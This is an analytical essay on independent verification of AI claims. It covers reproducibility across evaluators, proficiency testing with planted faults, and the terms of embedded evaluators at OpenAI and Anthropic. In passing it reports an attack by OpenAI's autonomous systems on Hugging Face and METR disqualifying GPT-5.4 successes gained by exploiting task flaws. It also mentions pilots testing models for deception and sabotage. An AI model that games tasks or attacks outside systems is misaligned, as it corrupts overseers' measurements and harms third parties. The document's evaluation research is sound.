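*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a procedure as part of a wider plan for independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. Before testing, the IVO records its plan, including the question, the system version and the evidence it needs. Its report separates the results of planned tests from anything it found by exploring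 further, which makes it harder for the IVO to search for a failure and present it as the result of a planned test.

The company then has a fixed period to respond, in which it can correct the problem or dispute the finding with reasons. If it makes a correction, the IVO retests the system in proportion to the change and checks that nothing else has broken. Technical disputes go to a panel of qualified IVOs that took no part in the original evaluation. Unresolved issues stay visible in the record.

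Disagreements about access follow a separate process. A company that objects to handing over information has to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority makes a final, binding decision. If the IVO still cannot get what it needs, it can issue a finding of "insufficient evidence". Without this option, an evaluator that lacks the records to confirm a shortfall might have to let the claim pass, and a developer could gain by withholding them. Kalkar and colleagues mention that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which depended on an outside software company for its data, did not give the state auditor credible, complete and timely records, and that this hampered later audits.

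These rules would have produced two findings for o3. The first would have been that the released model scored about 10% under Epoch AI's conditions. The second would have been that there was insufficient evidence to judge the 25% figure, because no outsider could run the December version.

A fair way to divide the burden of proof would be to have the evaluator go first. It would have to show that the gap exceeds the limit set in advance, that it tested a version and settings available to customers, and that its answer key and grader have low error rates. If it did, the developer would have to explain the gap or stop making the claim. There is a good case for putting the burden on the developer from the start, because it chose to publish the figure, profits from it and holds most of the relevant records. But outside evaluators make mistakes too, and if every low score obliged a developer to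 prove its claim again, a careless or hostile tester could easily cause a great deal of trouble.

"Unknown" would then be an acceptable explanation only for a limited time. A scheme could mark a claim as disputed as soon as the evaluator has met its share of the burden, and give the developer 10 days to reply, as CMS gives laboratories. The mark doesn't imply fault, so it need not wait for an appeal. Another 30 days should be enough in most cases to exchange records and rerun the test jointly, given that CAISI assessed an entire new model within 22 days of its release. If the cause was still unknown after that, the developer could keep quoting its 98% figure only alongside the outside figure of 95.5%.

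New versions complicate these deadlines. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply only to the system that the IVO examined. When the developer releases an update, the finding would lapse until someone reassesses it. That is right for a finding about how well a model works, but if an update also erased the record of disputed claims, a developer could overstate every model's reliability and avoid the consequences by releasing the next one. A scheme should therefore keep a history of how each developer's claims have held up, as CMS considers a laboratory's past compliance when it chooses a sanction. The history could also reveal small, repeated overstatements. Ten claims that each exceeded the outside figure by one standard error would all pass individually, but their average gap would be more than three standard errors from zero if the errors were independent.

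## How can the evaluators themselves be tested?

The people running a scheme that can mark a developer's claim as disputed need to know how far they can rely on its evaluators. Proficiency testing can check the evaluators too, by giving several of them the same model and the same question about it and comparing their results.

Repeatability is how closely an evaluator's results agree when it runs the same test again with the same setup. Reproducibility is how closely the results of different evaluators agree when each uses its own staff, software and computers. Laboratories express both as standard deviations:

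s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

Here s_r is the scatter of one evaluator's repeated results, s_L is the scatter of the evaluators' long-run averages, and s_R is the scatter of single results from different evaluators. If s_r is 1 point and s_L is 3 points, s_R is about 3.2 points. If every evaluator averaged 25 runs, s_r would fall to 0.2, but s_R would still be about 3. Evaluators usually calculate a score's margin of error from their own runs and questions, so it leaves out s_L. Measuring s_L requires comparing results from different evaluators.

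### Running the same test again

LLaMA 65B, which Meta released in 2023, is the standard example of two evaluators disagreeing. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites its two scores on the academic test MMLU, 63.7 with the test software HELM and 48.8 with another program, lm-eval-harness. The software caused the difference. For example, one program might ask a model to write the letter of its answer, while another compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each option.

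Two evaluators can report different results and both be right if they define the measure differently. Batzner and colleagues report that one program gave Llama-2-7B a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, of 5.47, while another gave it 8.79. The total prediction error was identical, but one program averaged it over words and the other over tokens, the fragments of words that models process. A scheme provider therefore has to define the quantity it wants measured before it can judge an evaluator's result to be wrong.

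Every Eval Ever is a public collection of evaluation results in a common format. To see how well old results hold up, the project reran fourteen HELM benchmarks on three small, older models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B). It then compared its scores with the official ones question by question, which was possible for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

The other three combinations all involved Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The official run and the rerun each had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but they had no questions in common. An update to a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same "random" selection picked different products. Batzner and colleagues noticed because they matched questions by their text. If they had matched them by number, they would have compared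 answers to different questions.

The largest mismatch among the other 39 was for Pythia on a reasoning test. The official run had recorded only empty answers and scored them zero. Pythia had produced text, but every answer began with a line break, which the software treated as the signal to stop, so it deleted everything that followed. The official score therefore did not measure Pythia's reasoning. In the rerun, which used different software to run the model, the answers were not empty and some were right.

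On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed in 92.2% of comparisons for Pythia, 92.0% for Vicuna and 92.7% for Falcon. The test requires models to choose their words partly at random, so some disagreement is normal. The official records also kept one answer per question, while the rerun kept five.

A figure like 92% is hard to judge without knowing how often the model succeeds. If a model has a chance p of getting each question right, two independent runs agree on p² + (1 − p)² of them. If p is 4%, the runs agree on 92.3% of questions, which is the best anyone could expect from a rerun. But an evaluator whose broken software marked every answer wrong would agree with the official run 96% of the time. A scheme should therefore also compare evaluators' average scores and have each evaluator repeat its own run to show how much agreement is possible.

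Some smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia. Batzner and colleagues could not isolate their cause, and the official records often lacked details of how the model had been run.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Governments have been testing models together since 2024 through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the network confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025.

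The Network held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published the results of a third in July 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an early exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The participants aimed to improve testing methods and treated the scores as secondary.

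One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, while the other institutes translated tasks and marked the agents' behaviour in their own languages. One agent behaved safely in 57.1% of the English tasks and 47.4% of the Farsi ones. Because only Singapore ran the main tests, this half could not show whether other institutes would have got the same scores.

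In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges. They first ran a common baseline to make sure their setups were consistent, then each changed different settings. This design is better for testing how settings affect a score than for testing whether institutes agree.

It does provide evidence on repeatability. Each model attempted each of the 79 tasks in the easier set ten times. One model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 tasks, and the other did so for 39. An evaluator that ran each task once would have got a different list of solved tasks each time it repeated the evaluation.

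The exercise also revealed faults in the test itself. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for phrases such as "service unavailable" found signs of similar faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable by other routes, so Seah and colleagues do not attribute all of these failures to the faults. But an evaluator that never reads its records would report them all as failures of the model.

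In 2026 the Network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model and keeping records. In its account of the meeting, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) does not mention a fourth joint exercise.

### Singapore and Korea compare results

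Two members ran something close to a proficiency test for evaluators that year. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe how the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested the same three agents on the same twelve office and customer-service tasks. One task was to arrange a meeting with another company without revealing that the employer was considering suing that company.

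The institutes agreed on the tasks and the marking criteria, and used the same AI model as judge. Each then built its own test software. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages, and their simulated customers, played by the same AI model, communicated with the agent in different ways. Each institute ran every task ten times per agent. The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safe handling of data:

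| Tasks and agent | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six tasks, Agent A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six tasks, Agent B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six tasks, Agent C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six tasks, Agent A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six tasks, Agent B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six tasks, Agent C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that scores are difficult to reproduce with independently built software, but on this measure the institutes agreed fairly well. Five of the six pairs differ by less than 5 points, and with about 60 runs on each side, the standard error of a difference is 7 to 9 points. The exception is Agent B, where the gap is 23 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. If the two setups were equivalent, about one in twenty sets of six comparisons would include at least one gap that large by chance. However, the test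 was too small to detect differences of 5 or 10 points, so it cannot establish that the setups are equivalent.

Singapore and Korea differed on Agent B almost entirely over correctness. Singapore judged it fully safe in all 60 runs and Korea in 59, but Singapore judged it fully correct in 35 runs and Korea in only 21.

The institutes also ranked the agents differently. On Korea's tasks, Singapore found that Agent B met 93.5% of the correctness criteria, Agent C 90% and Agent A 86%. Korea put Agent A first with 90%, followed by Agent B with 84.5% and Agent C with 74%. Some of this difference arose because Singapore left out 17 runs that reached its step limit, while none of Korea's runs reached its message limit. If Singapore had counted those 17 runs as meeting no criteria, its figures would have been 86.5% for B, 81% for A and 79% for C. That would have narrowed the gap between the institutes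 from 9 points to 2 for Agent B and from 15.5 to about 5 for Agent C, but widened it from 4 to 9 for Agent A. Some of the unfinished runs probably met a few criteria, so the true effect is smaller.

The simulated customers were another source of variation. In one run, an agent said it could not find the details of a flight booking, and the simulated customer made up a reservation number and flight times. An agent may get this kind of help in one institute's test but not in the other's.

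Both institutes used the same judge model, so if it fails to detect a certain kind of leak, both will miss it and their results will still match. This was probably a small problem here, because staff checked about a tenth of the runs by hand and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

It could be a bigger one in a scheme that took the evaluators' consensus as the right answer. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from survey sampling to show why. If the errors of n evaluators have a correlation of ρ with each other, together they are worth only

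n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent evaluators. With ρ at 0.5, even a hundred evaluators are worth less than two. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were scoring AI outputs rather than conducting audits, so the figure may not carry over exactly. But evaluators that all rely on the same few companies' models as judges will probably make many of the same mistakes.

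Comparing evaluators with each other also cannot show which one is right. Nobody knows how often Agent B really completes Singapore's tasks, so Singapore's 58% and Korea's 35% could both be wrong. To score evaluators, a provider needs test material with a known answer.

### Test material with known faults

A provider can create a test with a known answer by damaging a system on purpose. Suppose it takes an open-weight model and adds software that randomly replaces 10% of the model's correct answers with wrong ones. It gives evaluators both versions without telling them which is which. Evaluators with different setups may find that the original gets 75% or 80% right, but each should find that the altered version gives about a tenth fewer correct answers. This is like adding a weighed amount of a substance to a laboratory sample.

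If an evaluator measures 80% for the original, it should find about 72% for the altered version. Suppose it finds 77%. With 2,000 questions for each version, the 3-point drop has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it is almost four standard errors smaller than the expected 8-point drop. Perhaps the evaluator's grader accepts many wrong answers.

For faults that are either present or absent, such as revealing customers' passwords, the provider can give evaluators a mix of damaged and sound systems. An evaluator's detection rate is the share of damaged systems it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound systems it flags. The provider has to report both, because an evaluator could achieve a perfect detection rate by flagging everything.

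The provider can also plant faults in the test instead of the model. It could copy the mistakes that the joint exercise and the HELM reruns uncovered, by giving a task the wrong file name or having a server return empty answers. A good evaluator would notice that the model did not cause the failures. This may be the most useful kind of test material, since it shows whether evaluators check their records before publishing a low score.

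Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. A password that appears in every reply is obvious, but a real assistant might reveal one only to a customer who keeps asking. Providers could reduce this problem by reusing faults that developers have found and fixed in real products.

Certisyn, which sells verification services, has published a study of this kind on its own checking instrument. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the study comprised 2,940 evaluations of 60 cases with four families of faults. It gave a minimum detection rate for each family and found no false alarms in 60 clean controls.

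The true false-alarm rate could still be 4.9% after 60 clean results, because an instrument with that rate would have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 60 independent trials. Suppose such an instrument also had a 90% detection rate and checked 1,000 systems, of which 20 were faulty. It would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag about 48, so most of its alarms would be false. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean controls without a false alarm. The 2,940 evaluations average 49 per case, and repeated checks of the same case provide little evidence of how the instrument would handle a new one.

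The more serious weakness is that Certisyn was testing its own product. A provider in this position chooses the faults, knows where they are and can keep adjusting the instrument until it finds them. It will also tend to plant the kinds of faults it has already thought of, which its instrument is most likely to catch. And it need not publish poor results.

Certisyn let outsiders rerun a sample of the checks with a single command. That makes it harder to invent results, but a rerun uses the same cases, so it can't reveal problems that those cases miss. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the study did not test audits of AI agents. The study is a useful model for reporting an evaluator's performance, and it would provide much stronger evidence if someone else chose new faults and kept them secret from the company.

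### Certifying evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a formal system in which accredited bodies would test evaluators under ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for proficiency test providers in clinical testing and other fields. Where possible, the bodies would disguise the tests as routine work, as some forensic laboratories do.

Disguising a whole evaluation would be difficult. The Houston forensic laboratory could slip hundreds of fake cases into its workload because it handles so many real ones. An AI evaluator may have only a few clients a year, and a fake one would need a believable company, contract and product. It would be much easier to disguise part of the work. For example, a provider could ask a cooperative client to include 50 answers with known errors among the 2,000 the evaluator has to mark.

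Evaluators who passed would earn a credential that they had to renew periodically. An organisation's licence would depend on its staff holding up-to-date credentials, and would cover only certain kinds of work. For example, an organisation licensed to test AI tutors could not test hacking ability under the same licence. The licensing body would also review a random sample of each organisation's finished evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints.

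The Singaporean and Korean teams were both experienced, and the differences between their results seem to have come largely from their software and rules. A scheme should therefore test each organisation's whole process, not just its staff, and test it again after a major change to the software.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, so accreditation bodies can assess those certifiers against it. Kalkar and colleagues write that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit or certify AI evaluators yet exist, which is too broad if "evaluators" includes everyone who audits AI. But a management system consists of a company's policies and procedures, and a certifier can be good at reviewing them without being able to measure a model's error rate.

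The general standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, comes closer. It requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where suitable comparisons are available, for example through proficiency testing. An AI testing laboratory could seek accreditation under the standard, but it would still need a suitable proficiency testing scheme to join.

American states are also starting to recognise evaluators. A California law of September 2026 lets organisations apply for designation as independent verification organisations by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Another California law requires AI auditors to register by 2029, and Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five organisations. It is easier to check that methods are documented than that results are accurate, so these programmes could approve evaluators whose accuracy nobody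 has tested.

### A competent evaluator can use a bad method

An evaluator can follow a method perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, for a related purpose, an example from Certisyn's records of public web pages. Of 298 pages that had changed between visits, 294 were exactly as long as before. Evaluators who checked for changes by comparing page lengths would all agree with each other and miss those 294 changes.

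Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that a method can support the conclusions people draw from it. They point to forensic science, where researchers have reviewed the evidence behind whole techniques, and to nuclear regulation, where computer models of reactor accidents have to match experimental data. The equivalent for an AI test would be to compare models' scores with how well they later do the job that the test represents. If a test of medical questions ranks five models differently from doctors who check the models' work in hospitals, the test is a poor guide for hospitals, however carefully evaluators run it.

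Planted faults can help distinguish evaluators' mistakes from flaws in their method. If nine of ten evaluators find a fault and one does not, the tenth probably made a mistake. If all ten use the same method and none finds it, the method is more likely to be the problem, and retraining the evaluators would not help. The provider can check by giving the same system to evaluators who use a different method.

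Kalkar and colleagues propose that research bodies and measurement institutes carry out these validation studies and share the results. Evaluators would have to justify the method they chose for each question, and the licensing body would judge whether the justification was good enough. Some questions have no reliable method yet, and evaluators would have to tell clients so.

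## Who should run the tests, pay for them and publish the results?

A competent evaluator can still produce a misleading report if the developer chooses it, limits what it sees and decides what it may publish. Developers of frontier models usually have at least some of these powers. Kalkar and colleagues write that outside evaluations currently happen when a developer agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. They cite reports that some developers gave evaluators too little information about a model, or too little time to reach a confident conclusion.

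OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for outside assessors. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to check the facts and protect confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the result, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason to be lenient.

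Under one of the contract excerpts that OpenAI published alongside these terms, anything an assessor produces with an unreleased model is OpenAI's confidential information, and any publication requires written approval. Another excerpt allows researchers to publish results from generally released versions, as long as the publication is noncommercial. An evaluator working under terms like these needs permission to report a problem before launch, when the report would be most useful, and can publish more freely once customers are already using the model.

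### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators much deeper access in September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Anthropic said it would bring outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). People in the field call this arrangement embedding.

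Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs that they deceive their developers, argues for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Some of the worst risks can arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack.

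A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

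Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture tests that standard. Kalkar and colleagues say the partnership is meant to create a full-service evaluation practice, and cite it as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. Accenture is so large that one client's fees can hardly matter to its survival, but the people who run the new practice have good reason to keep Anthropic happy. Kalkar and colleagues propose a rule borrowed from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that stops financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Under this rule, an AI evaluator could not sell advice or help with fixing problems to a developer while evaluating it. A consulting firm would have to give up a large part of what it normally sells.

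OpenAI took longer to give details. In September it published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors.

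The four organisations are working with OpenAI on different terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

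Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which is evidence of its independence, but a company that the developer might one day buy is still an odd choice of independent assessor.

### How much access did OpenAI give?

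The outside assessors at OpenAI have less access than Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

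OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI is doing the pilot voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. Nightingale's researchers warn in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive finding.

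The other dispute is over publication. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

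The terms are still better than the ones OpenAI described in 2025. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, rule out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what it got and how refusals affected its conclusions. A reader who knows the evaluator asked for certain records and did not get them can at least trust the conclusion less, but still can't tell whether the missing evidence was harmless.

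These pilots test for deception, sabotage and failures of monitoring, which an outsider with an ordinary account would struggle to study. None of them measures how often a model gives customers correct answers, and a reliability test of a model already on sale needs far less help from the developer. Unlike an outside tester, though, an embedded evaluator could check how the developer arrived at its published figure, including how many times it ran the benchmark, which runs it left out and which version it used. In the dispute over o3 and FrontierMath, an embedded evaluator could have rerun the benchmark on the December version of the model, which OpenAI never released to the public.

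### What the main proposals leave to the developer

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes three functions of outside assessment. Confirmation checks the developer's own work, for example by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning. Robustness testing checks whether the conclusion still holds when outsiders use their own methods. Supplementation provides the developer with expertise or extra staff, perhaps to design a test in a specialised field.

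For a claim of 92% accuracy, confirmation would mean rerunning the same benchmark with the same settings, while a robustness test would use new questions. New questions are the better check because a rerun repeats any flaw in the benchmark. Supplementation is useful but does not check a claim. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. That may be sensible when few qualified assessors exist and each assessment takes weeks of staff time, but it lets the company under test decide whether the test happens. The report also leaves out general performance tests, so it was not meant as a plan for checking reliability.

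OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) concentrates on what an evaluation report should contain. A report should state whether the test was meant to find the most a model can do, compare models under equal conditions or probe safeguards, and how the evaluator looked for distortions such as leaked questions, broken tasks and models that cheat. In one example, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete, at a given success rate, tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR's reviewers disqualified successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tasks.

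This is good advice, and most of it would improve a reliability test too. But the playbook does not discuss who should choose or pay the evaluator, and a developer with control over publication could choose to publish the 13-hour figure rather than the 6-hour one. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding product. This is reasonable because many customers use Codex, as long as evaluators can also use other setups and report those results.

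The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for evaluators, has addressed the balance of power more directly with a standard called AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions. An evaluator needs enough access (at least the freedom to put its own questions to the model), enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time. It also needs control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. Transluce plans to use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

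Evaluators need enough computing power, a requirement that is easy to overlook. OpenAI's playbook cites a British government test of hacking ability in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. An evaluator relying on a small grant of credits from the developer might have had to stop at 10 million and report a figure that was much too low.

Adan and colleagues argue that an evaluator must be able to keep meeting such conditions. They examined twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators had at most partial independence when they designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding and model access the tests required. The same division appeared in the joint exercises of the international network of government institutes, where the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute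 designed tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At the lowest level, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. This matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

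A label like this would stop a company from presenting a brief review as a thorough audit, but it fits reliability testing less well. A scheme provider that tests a product through ordinary customers' accounts needs almost no information from the developer. Using those accounts also protects the provider against special treatment, which is one important form of deception. The provider could therefore reach a well-supported conclusion about one product's error rate without the deep access that the higher levels require, though it would learn nothing about the company's security or safety decisions.

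The paper's safeguards for independence would be useful in either case. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and people moving between the two would have to go through a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

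Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a form of embedding that is closer to proficiency testing. Evaluators would try to verify or disprove a specific safety claim made by the developer, and would report their findings publicly. Apollo concedes that embedding may not achieve much if evaluators lack access and resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

### Payment and choice

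Credit ratings are the standard warning about letting a company choose and pay its own examiner. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid rating agencies to grade their risk. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank denied the top grade, AAA, by one agency could go to another that would give it. Strict agencies therefore lost business to lenient ones. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top grades, and investors relied on those grades. The securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed. The investors needed accurate ratings, but the agencies' customers were the banks. A hospital would be in the same position if it relied on an evaluator chosen and paid by an AI developer.

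The government had also officially designated the agencies. Designation may keep out incompetent evaluators, but designated evaluators still have an incentive to please whoever chooses among them.

Developers can distort results by shopping around for evaluators, even if every evaluator is honest. Under one of the rules compared earlier, a single round of testing catches a 2.5-point shortfall 67% of the time. If a developer can hire three evaluators and publish only the best result, the shortfall is exposed only when all three catch it. The chance of that is 0.67³, or about 30%, if their results are independent. To prevent this, a scheme needs to record every evaluation publicly before its results are known.

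Clinical laboratories also pay the organisations that test them, and American laboratories can choose among several approved schemes. Proficiency testing still has value because paying gives a laboratory very little control. All participants in a round get the same kind of samples and the same scoring rules, so a provider cannot easily favour one of them. Regulations set the pass mark, and a missed round normally scores zero. By contrast, most AI evaluations have one client, a scope agreed with that client and a single report.

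Under the laboratory model, a provider could still attract customers by making the whole round easy, which may be one reason for complaints that forensic proficiency tests aren't hard enough. Competing providers of AI tests would face the same temptation, so somebody other than the developers would have to set minimum standards for the questions.

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations but have no say in who carries them out. Under their plan, the law would make developers pay a fee in advance, scaled to the expected workload. The money would go into a fund, and its administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither developers nor evaluators could help govern the fund. A public body would approve its budget and fees, and independent auditors would check its accounts every year.

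The fund would have a protected reserve for repeating evaluations, retesting and responding to incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto that work. Other money in the fund would pay for public reporting and for grants to develop shared methods, including proficiency tests for evaluators. Companies that adopt AI would also contribute once the system expanded to cover them.

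The precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite each support only part of this plan:

- Public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors. These fees pay for the oversight, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors.
- Drug companies pay fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. They cannot choose another reviewer, but the reviewer is a government agency and not a private evaluator from a pool.
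- Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. Sometimes the regulator appoints the reviewer, and sometimes the firm does.
- Meta pays for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, but the board would eventually run out of money if Meta stopped adding to the trust.

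Of these, the drug fees come closest to showing that a company can pay for its own examination without choosing the examiner. The Oversight Board shows why the payments would probably have to be compulsory. There are so few frontier developers that a voluntary fund might collapse if two large ones left.

A compulsory fund would have problems of its own. Its administrator would become the main buyer of evaluations, so evaluators might start telling it what it wanted to hear. The administrator could also assign work to evaluators who know little about the product, or take so long that the developer had already replaced the model. Kalkar and her three co-authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their field would gain from such a fund. Someone without a stake in the plan should therefore check the costs, though the authors' interest is no reason to reject it.

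A reliability scheme could start without a national fund, because testing one product costs relatively little. Marking 2,000 answers at ten minutes each would take about 333 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work for one expert. Writing and checking the questions would add more time, perhaps several times as much. For comparison, Apollo's pilot at OpenAI took six people four months, or 24 months of working time. A scheme provider could charge every developer a fixed fee before the round, as laboratory schemes do, and choose the evaluators itself.

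### Secrecy and publication

Some secrecy protects the public. An evaluation may reveal how to get past a model's safeguards or help someone build a weapon. Developers also have legitimate trade secrets, and Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples. It says it gives evaluators deep access because it cannot publish everything. The evaluators can share reasoned conclusions about evidence the public never sees. Scheme providers also need to keep their test questions secret, since a published question may end up in the next model's training data.

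Customers cannot use unpublished results, and when some results are withheld, those that do appear will tend to be the favourable ones. Publication also lets other researchers find an evaluator's mistakes, as they found faults in several well-known benchmarks. It gives a developer a reason to fix a problem that only its own staff and one evaluator would otherwise know about.

Tiered reporting is the usual compromise. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a summary or redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board and executives, and in some cases for regulators. Kalkar and colleagues divide the information more finely:

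| Reader | What the reader would receive |
|---|---|
| The company evaluated and the body that oversees evaluators | The full report and record |
| A regulator or court, if the company has to correct something | The full report and record, under the same security rules as evaluators |
| A panel or arbitrator settling a dispute | The parts that bear on the dispute |
| The developer of a model and a company that uses it | Findings about its own system, without the other's secrets |
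| Certifiers, standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous findings combined from many evaluations |
| The public | A statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations |

The public statement matters most to a buyer, and it could easily include too little information. An overall verdict alone, such as "verified", would work much like an AAA rating, which gave investors a conclusion but no indication of how much to trust it. The statement would need to be as specific as the reliability claim it covers and to include the error rates of the answer key and the grader.

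Publishing these figures would expose very little confidential information, because any customer with enough time could measure the error rate of a product already on sale. But the questions have to stay private while they are in use. After retiring them, the provider could publish a sample from each round so that outsiders could judge whether the questions were fair and realistic.

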